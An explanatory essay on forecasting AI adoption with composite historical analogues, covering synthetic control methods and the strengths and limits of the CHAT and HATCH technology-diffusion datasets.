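# Historical technology datasets as donor pools for forecasting AI

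## What a donor pool is and what it asks of the data

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with an earlier technology. A forecaster who expects slow economic effects might cite electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked, while one who expects fast effects might cite the smartphone. These comparisons are hard to check because the forecaster picked the precedent. A composite historical analogue replaces the single precedent with a weighted average of several, with weights chosen by how closely the average matches AI's own record so far. Each past technology that may receive weight is a donor, and the full set is the donor pool.

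The term "donor pool" comes from synthetic control, a statistical method that economists developed in the 2000s to estimate a policy's effect on a whole state or country. The method has demanding data requirements, and the value of a composite forecast of AI depends largely on how well existing datasets on past technologies meet them.

### California and its donors

In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for campaigns against smoking. Cigarette sales fell afterwards, but they had already been falling, so the drop alone does not show the law's effect. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimated how many packs Californians would have bought without the law.

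The average of other states was a poor comparison, at 114 packs per person in 1988 against 90 in California, so Abadie and his co-authors constructed a closer one. They began with the other 49 states and excluded 11 that had started large tobacco control programmes or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, which left a donor pool of 38. They then found the weighted average of those states that most resembled California before the law on seven measures: income, the price of cigarettes, the share of young people, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988.

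In symbols, let California be unit 1 and the donors units 2 to $J+1$. Let $X_{hj}$ be the value of measure $h$ in state $j$, and let $v_h$ express how much that measure matters for predicting cigarette sales. The method chooses the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{h} v_h\Big(X_{h1}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

The estimate of California's sales without the law, in any later year $t$, is then the same weighted average of what the donors actually sold:

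$$\hat{Y}_{1t}=\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

Five states received weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). The other 33 received zero. This synthetic California closely matched the real one over the 19 years of data before the law, and in 1988 the two figures were 91.6 and 90.1 packs per person. They then diverged, and by 2000 annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower in the real California than in the synthetic one. That gap is the estimated effect of the law. As a check, the same procedure was applied to each of the 38 donors as if it had passed the law. None diverged as much from its synthetic version after 1988, relative to how closely the two had matched before.

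Because the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, the composite stays within the range the donors span, whereas ordinary regression can extrapolate beyond it. These constraints also tend to leave only a few donors with any weight, which makes the result easy to challenge. A reader who knows that Nevada was odd in the 1980s can point that out and see how much the result depends on Nevada. I think this is the method's main attraction for historical analogy.

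Why should a good match before the event tell us anything about the years after it? The justification is a model in which each state's outcome is the sum of a few parts:

$$Y_{jt}=\delta_t+\theta_t Z_j+\lambda_t\mu_j+\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a trend common to all states, $Z_j$ and $\mu_j$ are a state's observed and unobserved traits, $\theta_t$ and $\lambda_t$ are the effects of those traits, which change over time, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise. A composite that tracks California for many years has probably matched its unobserved traits as well as its observed ones, since a chance match is unlikely to last two decades. If the traits match, the composite should keep responding as California would have.

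### When the donors are technologies

States can be compared in the same calendar year, such as Utah and California in 1975. But the telephone and the smartphone spread a century apart, so a forecaster has to line technologies up by age, comparing the tenth year of one with the tenth year of another.

Cricket forecasting offers a precedent for this. *mRSC* (Amjad, Misra and colleagues, 2019) adapted synthetic control to predict a series when time is "relative and not absolute" and the donors have already passed through the period to be predicted. The paper tested the method on a form of cricket in which a team bats for at most 300 balls, so time can be measured in balls bowled. It matched innings that had reached ball 180 against about 2,400 earlier ones, then used the later part of those earlier innings to forecast the rest. Over some 750 innings, the median error was 2.7% for the next 30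 balls and 5.1% for all 120 remaining balls.

That is a good result, and it shows that alignment by age can work. It also shows how favourable the conditions were. Every innings starts at ball one, under the same rules, and scorers count runs the same way each time. Technologies offer perhaps a hundred donors where cricket offered thousands, and people disagree about when most of them began. (Amjad and colleagues also dropped the rule that weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so their accuracy does not carry over directly to the version used for California.)

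Alignment by age also has a drawback. In the model above, $\delta_t$ and $\lambda_t$ stand for forces that act on all units at once. When $t$ is age, those forces have to be regularities in how technologies develop, such as a slow start or a flattening as the market fills. Wars and recessions are no longer common shocks. The Depression began when the telephone was more than fifty years old and the electric household refrigerator was under twenty, so it falls in different columns of the aligned data and becomes noise. The method assumes that technologies share enough of an age pattern to make up for this, but whether they do is an empirical question.

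Forecasting AI also has a different aim. California's analysts already knew what California did after 1988 and wanted to measure the gap between that and the composite. A forecaster of AI has no later record and no intervention to assess, so the composite itself is the forecast. *Differentially Private Synthetic Control* (2023) notes that the method can also predict a target's future when nothing has set it apart from its donors. *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data* (2018) links synthetic control to the "method of analogues", an older approach to predicting time series. If AI is now at age $A$, the forecast for a later age $a$ is the weighted average of what the donors did at age $a$. A ten-year forecast therefore needs donors with records that run at least ten years past AI's present age.

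Dropping the causal question removes some problems but adds another, because nobody can check the forecast until the outcome arrives. A partial substitute is what *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2021) calls backdating. In a study of German reunification, Abadie and his co-authors pretended that it had happened in 1980 instead of 1990, fitted the weights to earlier data, and found that the composite still tracked West German income per head through the 1980s. A forecaster can do the same with AI by hiding the latest part of its record, or with any donor by forecasting it from the other donors. Abadie also points out that researchers can publish their weights before the later outcomes exist. Forecasters seem almost obliged to do this, since otherwise they could too easily try several pools and keep the one that produces the forecast they like best.

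### What the data must supply

Abadie's review is largely about when synthetic control should not be used. He wrote it for the study of policies, but most of his conditions also apply to technologies, where some are harder to meet.

Every donor must be measured on the same outcome as the target. For cigarettes, that was simply packs per person. Abadie notes that weights summing to one make sense only for quantities that do not depend on a unit's size, such as prices, or that analysts have corrected for size, such as income per head. A weighted average of one quarter telephones and three quarters steel has no meaning if one series counts phones per person and the other counts tons. Converting every series to growth rates gives a common unit but can increase noise. If the noise in each year is independent, the change from one year to the next has twice the noise variance of a single year's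 level.

Technology series raise a further difficulty because nearly all of them trend strongly. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) explains that matching the raw series can favor donors whose independent trends happen to resemble the target's, while filtering out the trends can discard the shared movement that makes donors informative. I know of no approach that is safe for every series, so a forecaster should probably try both and be wary of the forecast if the results differ.

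The length of the overlap also matters. California had 19 annual observations before the law. If AI's history starts with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, annual data up to late 2026 give about four. With so few points, a close fit is easy to get, and Abadie warns that a larger donor pool makes it easier still, because more donors mean more ways to match by luck. Amjad and colleagues demonstrated the problem with weekly sales at a Walmart store. Given 15 weeks of history, the earlier single-measure version of their method fitted one group of departments with a mean squared error of 1.5 million, but its error over the following weeks was 21 million. In one department it predicted negative sales. Given 108 weeks, it fitted the history less closely, with an error of 4.2 million, but its forecast error fell to 3.3 million.

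Their remedy was to match on several measures at once, so that sales in other departments helped to set the weights. With 15 weeks of history, this cut the forecast error by a factor of four to seven. A forecaster of AI could try the same with users, spending and prices together, but only if the donor data include those measures too. Monthly figures help less than one might hope, because they turn four yearly points into almost fifty but still cover only four years of a technology's life. A longer record is not always better either, since Abadie cautions that the relation between a target and its donors can change over a long period.

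The target must also lie within the range of the donors. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person of any state in the California study in every year before 1989, so no average of other states could match it. The mean squared error of its fit before the law was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is that poor. AI may also fall outside the range of its donors on some measures.

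Even when the target lies within the donors' range, an average of very different donors can mislead. Suppose two technologies each start at 10% of their eventual users and follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, one reaching 90% in 10 years and the other in 50. Their equal-weight average is 56% after 10 years and 80% after 30, whereas a technology that takes 30 years to reach 90% would be at 32% and 90%. The average rises quickly and then very slowly, a pattern that neither donor followed. Abadie recommends restricting the pool to units that resemble the target, or penalising weight on donors that are far from it.

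Amjad and colleagues found that limiting the donors to earlier innings by the same team made the forecasts worse. This seems to conflict with Abadie, but I don't think it refutes Abadie, because all their donors were cricket innings and so the wider pool already consisted of similar units. The result does count against narrowing the pool by label. A forecaster who admits only digital technologies because AI is digital may be making the same mistake as one who admits only innings by the same team.

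Donors must also be unaffected by the target. Abadie and colleagues worried that anti-smoking sentiment in California might have spread to other states and lowered cigarette sales there. Most old technologies meet this requirement because the relevant part of their history ended before modern AI began, but computer chips do not. Demand from AI affects chip prices, and chip prices affect the price of AI, so a pool that includes recent chip prices partly compares AI with itself.

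Last, researchers have to be able to state how they chose the donors. In California's case the rules were explicit, and the results held up when the discarded states were added back. More importantly, a state is in the data whether or not its people smoke. A technology usually enters a historical dataset because somebody thought it worth counting, often after it had succeeded. Weighting cannot correct this survivorship bias, because a weighted average always lies between its highest and lowest donors. A pool made only of technologies that spread can therefore produce only forecasts that AI will spread, though it may still help estimate how fast.

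### Three kinds of outcome

Datasets on past technologies record three kinds of outcome, and they suit different forecasts.

Adoption data measure how widely people use a technology. Extensive measures count the share of possible adopters who have it at all, such as the percentage of households with a washing machine. Intensive measures count how much of it is in use or how much people produce with it, such as phones per person or tons of steel. The difference matters for AI because an extensive measure counts a person who asks a chatbot one question a month and a firm that runs software agents all day as one adopter each.

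Cost and performance data track how much a technology delivers for the money, or how well it works. The useful series hold the service fixed, such as the price of a kilowatt-hour, so a fall means the same thing became cheaper. For AI, the equivalent would be the price of a fixed level of capability.

The third kind consists of jumps, or discontinuities, where a measure of progress leapt ahead of its earlier trend. Researchers express a jump's size as the number of years of previous progress it equals. A list of jumps cannot enter the weighted average, because it contains separate events rather than a continuous series, but it can serve as a correction. Averaging smooths out jumps because they happen at different ages in different donors, and a separate count of them gives some idea of how often a smooth forecast will fail.

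A forecast of AI's adoption therefore needs a different donor pool from a forecast of its price, and no dataset is a good pool for every forecast. Whether a dataset suits a particular forecast depends partly on what it measures and whether an AI series measures the same thing. It also depends on whether each technology's series starts at invention, at first sale, or in the first year with available figures, because moving a donor's start by a decade can turn a close match into a bad one. Coverage matters too, both of technologies and of the countries or households that used them.

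Comin and Hobijn's *The CHAT Dataset* describes its collection of more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800 as an "unbalanced panel", which means that different series cover different years. Standard synthetic control needs a value for each donor at every age it compares. One way to fill the gaps is to treat each history as a continuous curve, as *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time* (2021) does in its version of the method, and to read the missing values off a curve fitted through the surviving points. These estimates are tolerable in the middle of a long record. They are much less so at the beginning, which a forecaster has to match to AI, because statisticians had often not yet started to count.

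## CHAT: two centuries of technology use across countries

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT) to study why some countries are so much richer than others, not to make forecasts. Most of the gap comes from how productively countries use their labour and capital, rather than from how much of each they have. Technology is a likely reason, so Comin and Hobijn measured which technologies each country used and how much. They collected annual figures on 104 technologies in 161 countries, starting in the early nineteenth century for steamships and ending in 2003.

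CHAT was designed to compare countries, and this shaped its data. An economist comparing Kenya with Japan needs figures on the same technology for both countries, but can do without figures from the technology's first decade, which AI forecasters need most.

### What the 104 technologies are

Of the 104 technologies in CHAT, 44 are in healthcare and 19 in transport. Agriculture, telecommunications and textiles have eight each, steel has seven, finance five and tourism two. Comin and Hobijn class the remaining three (electricity production, computers and internet use) as general purpose technologies, meaning ones that the whole economy uses. A forecaster who thinks AI belongs in that class has three close comparisons in the dataset.

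CHAT counts each data series as a "technology". Ten of the 19 transport series count ships, by number and by tonnage, under sail, steam and motor, and another five count railway track, passengers or freight. The healthcare series include hip replacements, hospital beds and the percentage of tonsillectomies performed without a hospital stay. Comin and Hobijn deliberately chose a broad definition and left each user to pick a suitable subset. That is reasonable for a public dataset, but it means the donor pool contains far fewer than 104 distinct technologies, and a forecaster who includes all ten ship series gives shipping ten opportunities to match AI by chance.

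Coverage is also uneven. In an early version of CHAT, described in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), electricity production covered 149 countries from 1895. Most of the healthcare series began between 1960 and 1995 and covered fewer than 30 countries, all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The median country had data spanning at least three five-year periods for 28 technologies, compared with 80 for the United States and four for Belize.

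Published sizes for CHAT differ because they describe different versions and samples of the dataset. Its predecessor, the Historical Cross-Country Technology Adoption Dataset (HCCTAD), covered 25 technologies in 23 developed economies and had nothing on agriculture, finance, health or tourism. The 2006 version had about 115 technologies, including 49 healthcare series and 14 steel series. For the 2009 release, Comin and Hobijn cut the healthcare series to 44 and the steel series to seven. They count 161 countries in that release, while *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* gives 166. Anyone who reuses CHAT should say which version they used.

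### Why the authors preferred intensity

CHAT contains three kinds of series. Some measure capital goods, such as the tonnage of sailing ships. Others measure tasks done, such as tons of steel made in a particular type of furnace. The rest count users, such as households that subscribe to cable television.

Earlier research on the spread of technology mostly used extensive measures, which count adopters. Comin and Hobijn give three reasons for relying mainly on intensive ones. An extensive measure needs a list of possible adopters, and that list can grow as the technology improves. It also requires surveys of individual farms, firms or households, which few countries have for more than a few years. Finally, it doesn't measure how intensively adopters use the technology. In cotton mills around 1910, the number of spindles each worker tended explained most of the productivity gap between countries,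 although all of them had spindles.

An intensive measure avoids these problems by mixing two things together. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, take credit cards as their example:

$$\frac{\text{card payments}}{\text{population}}=\frac{\text{cardholders}}{\text{population}}\times\frac{\text{card payments}}{\text{cardholders}}.$$

However, the left-hand side alone doesn't show which factor changed. If AI queries per person double, twice as many people may be using AI, or the same people may be using it twice as much. A forecaster who matches such a series to CHAT's donors faces this ambiguity in both the AI series and the donor series.

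### Two ways to remove the units

Comin and Hobijn describe two ways to make technologies with different units comparable. In one, they divide each series by population, take the logarithm and include a separate constant, or dummy, for every technology in every year. Leaving out other explanatory variables, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{Y_{ict}}{P_{ct}}=d_{it}+u_{ict},$$

where $Y_{ict}$ is the amount of technology $i$ in country $c$ in year $t$, $P_{ct}$ is the population and $d_{it}$ is the dummy. A switch from kilowatt-hours to megawatt-hours subtracts the same number, $\ln 1000$, from every country's figure. The dummy absorbs it, and $u_{ict}$, the country's distance from the average, stays the same.

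This method works well for an economist who studies differences between countries. But it discards $d_{it}$, the average path along which electricity or the telephone spread, and a forecaster needs that path because it is the donor's history.

The other approach is the usage lag, which measures how many years a country is behind the United States in using a technology. Comin and Mestieri give two examples. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had last produced in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

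The lags for computers and electricity, though both measured in years, don't show that computers spread three times as fast. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses American figures on personal computers that start in 1981, so no country's lag in 2002 could exceed 21 years, however few computers it had. The limit was 12 years for internet use in 2002 and 68 years for electricity in 1970.

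A lag also depends on how fast American use was growing. A country with half the American level of use is ten years behind if American use doubles every ten years, but only two years behind if it doubles every two years. The United States has a lag of zero in every technology by definition. Researchers can therefore use usage lags to rank Spain against Uruguay in computers, but not to rank computers against electricity.

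Comin and colleagues calculated how far up to 185 countries lagged behind the United States in the use of ten technologies. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Ford sold its first Model T. The countries furthest behind in electricity in 1950 tended to be furthest behind in personal computers half a century later. The United States was not always ahead, and in 2000, 28 of 145 countries had more cell phones per person.

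### Arrival times and later use

The usage lag compares levels of use. Comin and his co-authors also estimated when each technology first reached each country, which they call the adoption lag and count in years from invention. Few countries recorded the arrival, so the estimate comes from the shape of the later data. A simplified version of the curve in Comin and Mestieri's chapter is

$$y_{ict}=\beta_{1,ic}+\beta_{2,i}\,t+\beta_{3,i}\ln(t-\tau_i-D_{ic})+\varepsilon_{ict},$$

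where $y_{ict}$ is the log of use, $\tau_i$ is the year of invention and $D_{ic}$ is the adoption lag. The constant $\beta_{1,ic}$ moves a country's curve up or down, and $D_{ic}$ moves it left or right. The full version also adjusts for national income. The logarithm reflects an assumption that the first versions of a technology to reach a country add a great deal to productivity and that each later version adds less.

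Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reached one country in 1920 and another in 1950. In 1960 the logarithmic term adds $\beta_3/40$ a year to growth in the first country and $\beta_3/10$ in the second. The second country's curve is still bending sharply, while the first's is almost straight. The arrival date can be inferred from this difference in curvature even if the records start after it, but not once a curve has straightened out.

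Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. In their 2008 draft, the average was 47 years, and about two thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs gave usable estimates. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in the draft's estimated lags, and differences between countries for 18%. This is a problem for a composite forecast, because the result depends heavily on which donor technologies are chosen.

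Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 139 countries and 25 of CHAT's 104 technologies, keeping only those with data on both rich and poor countries and on the early phase of adoption. They estimated the general shape of each curve mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and then fitted the lags for all countries. Of 1,841 technology-country pairs, 1,189 gave usable estimates. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for cotton-spinning spindles to six for the internet. When they let the curvature differ between countries, they could not reject a common curvature in 94% of cases, and the lags hardly changed. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, adds newer digital and energy technologies for a total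 of 31 and reports an average lag of 41 years.

Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention, and the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed. Comin and Mestieri regressed the log of the adoption lag on the year of invention, separately for 17 Western countries (their label, which includes Japan) and for the rest. Their fitted lines imply typical lags of about 37 years in the Western countries and 79 years in the rest for a technology invented in 1820, and about 12 and 16 years for one invented in 1970.

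Some of this decline could be an artefact of the data ending in 2003. The internet is dated to 1983, so no lag for it could be longer than 20 years, while lags for spindles, dated to 1779, could exceed two centuries. This cutoff can't explain all of the decline, though, because average lags had already fallen from about 70 years for railways to 36 years for cars, and both had ample time to reach late adopters.

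The gap in how much countries used a technology after it arrived shows the opposite trend, widening for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri measured each country's long-run use, relative to its income, as a percentage of the Western average. The average country stood at 47%. Outside the West, the fitted line falls from about 55% for 1820 technologies to about 26% for 1970 technologies. In their model, the two trends together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

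For forecasting AI, the results on intensity of use are probably more useful than the results on arrival. They show that a technology can arrive almost everywhere and still be used far less in some countries than in others. AI's adoption lag may be close to zero, because anyone with a browser can open a new chatbot on the day of its release unless a government or the developer blocks it. Every donor in CHAT has a longer lag, so no composite of them can match it.

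### How often S-curves fail

Forecasters often assume that adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

$$L_t=\frac{\delta_1}{1+e^{-(\delta_2+\delta_3 t)}},$$

with a fixed ceiling $\delta_1$ and a speed $\delta_3$. Comin and colleagues tried to fit one to each of 5,700 pairs of a technology and a country, and judged the curve a poor description in 3,507 of them, or 62%.

In 1,319 of the failed cases, the data had too little curvature to fit any logistic. In 462, the fitted curve declined even though no better technology had appeared, as with cars per person in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars. The fitted curve put the start of adoption implausibly early in 224 cases, sometimes before the technology was invented, and implausibly late in 331. The remaining 1,171 pairs involved technologies whose ceiling kept rising, such as air travel and electricity.

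The 62% failure rate is too harsh, since a series often lacks curvature only because its data start late. Comin and Mestieri report a recount that excluded those cases and the technologies in decline, leaving 2,084 failures among 3,921 pairs, or 53%. More than half of these failures were rising-ceiling cases, which the researchers had identified by judgement, classifying each technology as a whole. Without them, only about a quarter of the pairs fail.

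Rising ceilings are still a problem for forecasters. The share of households with electricity cannot pass 100%, but the electricity each household uses can keep growing for a century. A logistic curve fitted to the early years of electricity use per household predicts a plateau that never comes. The share of farmland under modern crop varieties, an extensive measure, did follow an S-curve in the same dataset. The share of people who use AI could plausibly level off in the same way while the computation they consume keeps growing.

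Fit statistics are a poor way to tell when a logistic is the wrong curve. Where Comin and colleagues could fit a logistic at all, it explained more than 90% of the variance in 92% of cases, but almost any rising curve will explain that much of the variance in a series that mostly rises.

### Breaks, borders and decline

Statistical agencies can change their definitions many times over two centuries. Danish shipping figures excluded ferries and fishing vessels until 1831 and included them afterwards. Both versions exist for 1831, so Comin and Hobijn used the overlap to extend the newer definition backwards. They treated other breaks in a similar way, always taking the latest definition as the standard. This removes the false jump at each break, but it assumes that the excluded part changed at the same rate as the rest, so the adjusted series would miss any unusually fast growth in Danish ferries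 during the 1820s.

Borders also change. When one successor kept most of the territory, Comin and Hobijn joined the old and new countries into a single series, as with the Soviet Union and Russia or West Germany and Germany. When a country split into more equal parts, as Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia did, they treated the whole and the parts as separate countries. A joined series can jump when the border changes. Dividing by population removes much of the jump, but not all, because East Germans owned fewer cars and telephones per person than West Germans.

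Many old technologies are in decline for much of their record. Sailing ships, telegrams and Bessemer steel gave way to better technologies, so a user who wants only the period of growth has to decide where to cut the series. Comin and Hobijn suggest three possible points: the invention of the successor, the year when the ranking and spread of countries stabilize, or the year when use peaked in each country. The successor's invention can be far too early a cutoff for poor countries, which often take up an old technology long after richer ones have replaced it.

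Cutting each series at its peak is the most practical choice, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1880 knew that sail had peaked. It also leaves only donors that never fall, so the composite can never predict a decline in AI use. Keeping the declines, however, means averaging one technology's replacement with another's growth. Running the forecast both ways would at least show how much the result depends on the cut.

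### The 2022 update

CHAT ends in 2003. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended many of its series to about 2020 with figures from the World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and others, and added new series such as solar and wind power. They replaced a CHAT series when the newer source was longer and fuller, as with computers, cell phones and internet users. When two sources agreed closely, they blended them over the years of overlap. For air cargo, they took CHAT's level and applied the newer source's growth rates. They kept separate series when the definitions did not match.

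The joins between sources are worth checking. For the blended series, Kenny and Yang write that the newer source gets the most weight in "year one" of the overlap, which smooths the transition only if year one is the latest year. If it is the earliest, the blending creates the jumps it should prevent. Their replication code should show which year they mean.

For steel, they found a gap of about 47% between CHAT and the newer figures and dropped the CHAT data. But they calculated CHAT's total from Bessemer and oxygen furnaces alone, leaving out the open-hearth and electric-arc steel that CHAT also records. That omission may explain much of the gap, in which case the CHAT steel data are worth re-examining.

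Kenny and Yang then filtered the series for their own analysis, such as by requiring at least 20 years of data and a minimum number of poor countries. This left 34 series, two of which contain identical measles vaccination figures under different names. The update did not bring every series up to date. The data for radios end in 2000, for television sets in 2002, and for passenger-kilometres by air in 1993.

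They found that poor countries had caught up strongly in technologies that consumers use directly. In 1980 the poorest fifth of countries had almost no cell phones, and by 2020 they had 64% as many subscriptions per person as the richest fifth. The results for production technologies were more mixed, and the gap between the poorest and richest countries widened for tractors and air travel.

This can be consistent with the diverging intensity that Comin and Mestieri found, because the two papers make different comparisons. Kenny and Yang followed each technology through time, mostly measuring use per person. Comin and Mestieri estimated one long-run level for each technology in each country, relative to income, and compared older inventions with newer ones. In their estimates, the average country reached about 73% of Western intensity for mail and 48% for cell phones. Cell phone use in poor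 countries can therefore grow every year and still end up further behind the West than mail use did.

### Which histories CHAT can supply

CHAT's best donors for a forecast of AI use are its long American series on electricity, communications and transport, though most of these don't cover the technology's earliest years. The table combines invention dates and average lags from Comin and Mestieri with the first year of each American series that Comin and colleagues used.

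| Technology | Invention | First US figure | Years missing | Average adoption lag, all countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1880 | 4 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1902 | 20 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 1900 | 15 | 36 |
| Trucks | 1885 | 1904 | 19 | 37 |
| Air cargo | 1903 | 1928 | 25 | 42 |
| Air passengers | 1903 | 1930 | 27 | 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 1981 | 8 | 14 |
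| Cell phones | 1973 | 1984 | 11 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 1990 | 7 | 6 |

If AI is four years old, counting from ChatGPT, only the telephone has data for the same age, and only a single figure. Dating technologies from their commercial launch helps. For example, the computer series would be complete from the start if it were dated from 1981, when the first IBM PC went on sale. But a forecaster who changes the donors' start dates this way should apply the same rule to AI, and it is not obvious which AI product corresponds to the IBM PC.

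Another difficulty is that CHAT measures the three general purpose technologies differently. It records electricity as output, computers as machines and the internet as users. Internet users per person is a share of the population, so it must level off, while electricity per person has no such limit. A forecaster could reasonably use the internet series for AI users and the electricity series for AI computation, but a blend of the two would not describe either quantity.

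CHAT is stronger on how use spreads between countries. Comin and colleagues ranked countries by their use of each technology and compared each ranking with the countries' average ranks across all technologies. The median correlation was 0.78, or 0.54 among OECD members alone. A forecaster with an estimate of AI use in the United States could therefore use past lags in computers and internet access to estimate how far other countries will trail, with more confidence for a country like Tanzania than for an OECD member like Denmark.

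CHAT mostly does not measure the quality of technologies. It counts a car in 1910 the same as a car in 2000, though Comin and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in quality matter. Any count of AI queries has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because the models behind the queries change within months.

CHAT also has survivorship bias. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented over two centuries. That assumption may do little harm when comparing rich and poor countries, but it is harder to accept in a forecast. CHAT includes technologies that succeeded and were later displaced, such as the telegram and the sailing ship, but it has no series for the airship or the videophone, which never caught on.

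## HATCH and household adoption curves: how fast technologies spread

Comin and Hobijn built CHAT to explain why countries differ. HATCH, a newer dataset, was built to study how fast a new technology can grow, which is closer to what a forecaster of AI needs. The technology of interest was carbon dioxide removal, a group of methods for taking the gas out of the atmosphere and storing it. Most of these methods have almost no adoption record, so HATCH contains the records of older technologies for comparison.

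Gregory Nemet, Jenna Greene and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023) alongside a first analysis. According to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Nemet’s work informs discussions on scaling of carbon removal technologies* (2023), the analysis covered 148 technologies in 11 categories. Nemet's team compared how fast these technologies grew with how fast carbon removal would need to grow to help keep warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees Celsius. The required growth was within the historical range, near the top. Company announcements and government targets implied much faster growth than the historical record.

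This is a simpler use of donors than synthetic control because it needs only the range of past growth, without weights. An AI forecast outside that range should come with an explanation, though it may still be right. *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage* goes further and uses historical analogues to model the adoption of a single carbon removal method.

### The 2026 expansion

The 2023 release contained a mostly global version of the dataset and a larger version with many more national series. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) used an extended form of the larger version in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They kept every national series with at least ten data points, for a total of 5,990 series and 226,704 observations on 130 technologies in 228 countries.

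The technologies in HATCH range from canals and flush toilets to podcasting and nuclear weapons. Like CHAT, HATCH lists some things more than once. At least 13 of its entries are vaccines, including the first and third doses of the same diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine as separate technologies. A forecaster should merge such entries before choosing weights.

HATCH has United States data on 120 of its 130 technologies, but the median country has data on only 23. The median technology has data from 18 countries, and 42 technologies have data from only one. For those 42, nobody can tell from the dataset whether a fast rise reflects the technology or the country.

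### Turning a history into a speed

HATCH mixes several kinds of measure, including market shares, annual production, installed capacity and numbers of units. Greene and colleagues made the series comparable by fitting each one with a logistic curve, as Comin and colleagues had done with CHAT. They write it as

$$f(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling, and $k$ is the steepness. While use is far below the ceiling, it grows at a rate of about $k$ a year. Switching from tons to kilograms multiplies $L$ by a thousand but leaves $k$ unchanged, so we can use $k$ to compare how fast steelworks and telephone networks spread, even though they are measured in different units.

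Steepness is hard to picture, but it converts easily into years. Use stands at 10% of the ceiling when $e^{-k(t-t_0)}=9$ and at 90% when the same term equals $1/9$. The time between those two points, the growth duration, is therefore

$$\Delta T=\frac{\ln 81}{k}\approx\frac{4.39}{k}.$$

A steepness of 0.16 gives 27.5 years, and a steepness of 0.4 gives 11.

A computer will find some best-fitting logistic for most series, whether or not the curve makes sense. Greene and colleagues therefore dropped any series in which the curve explained less than 95% of the variance. They also dropped series with a negative $k$, which means decline, and series with a $k$ above 1, which they considered possibly implausible. These filters left 1,750 series on 112 technologies. (One passage in the unedited manuscript gives 1,555 out of 5,599 instead, but the counts in its tables add up to 1,750.)

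So the headline results describe the 29% of series that look most like smooth S-curves. That selection may be reasonable in a study of what makes S-curves steep, but it hides from forecasters how often adoption stalls, restarts or follows no clear curve. The CHAT results suggest that these outcomes are common.

The upper limit on $k$ matters more for AI. A steepness of 1 corresponds to a growth duration of 4.4 years, so the filtered sample excludes anything faster. Some of the excluded series are probably bad fits, as Greene and colleagues feared, but others could be the best precedents for an application that spreads over the internet. A forecaster who uses HATCH should examine the excluded fast series individually in the unfiltered data.

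### Which technologies spread fastest

The median steepness in the filtered sample is 0.16, which corresponds to 27.5 years to grow from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The medians differ considerably between groups. The table converts the steepness Greene and colleagues report for each group into years.

| Group | Median k | Growth duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Category** | | |
| Digital | 0.26 | 17 |
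| Energy supply | 0.26 | 17 |
| Food and health | 0.20 | 22 |
| Appliances | 0.13 | 34 |
| Transportation | 0.12 | 37 |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 |
| **Complexity** | | |
| Simple | 0.19 | 23 |
| Design-intensive | 0.15 | 29 |
| Complex | 0.12 | 37 |
| **Main adopters** | | |
| Individuals | 0.22 | 20 |
| Firms | 0.16 | 27 |
| Both | 0.12 | 37 |

The median energy supply series, in a category that includes solar and wind power, was as steep as the median digital series. This is surprising because people who expect AI to spread quickly often cite its digital nature as the reason. The fastest quarter of energy series had growth durations of about nine years or less, compared with about 13 years or less for the fastest quarter of digital series.

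Newer technologies spread faster. Greene and colleagues report that median steepness rose from 0.10 for the oldest technology in the dataset, commercialised in 1743, to 0.61 for the newest, commercialised in 2011, while growth duration fell from 44 years to 7.2. On their fitted line, steepness rises by 0.02 for each decade later that a technology reached the market, which would cut a growth duration of 27.5 years to about 24.

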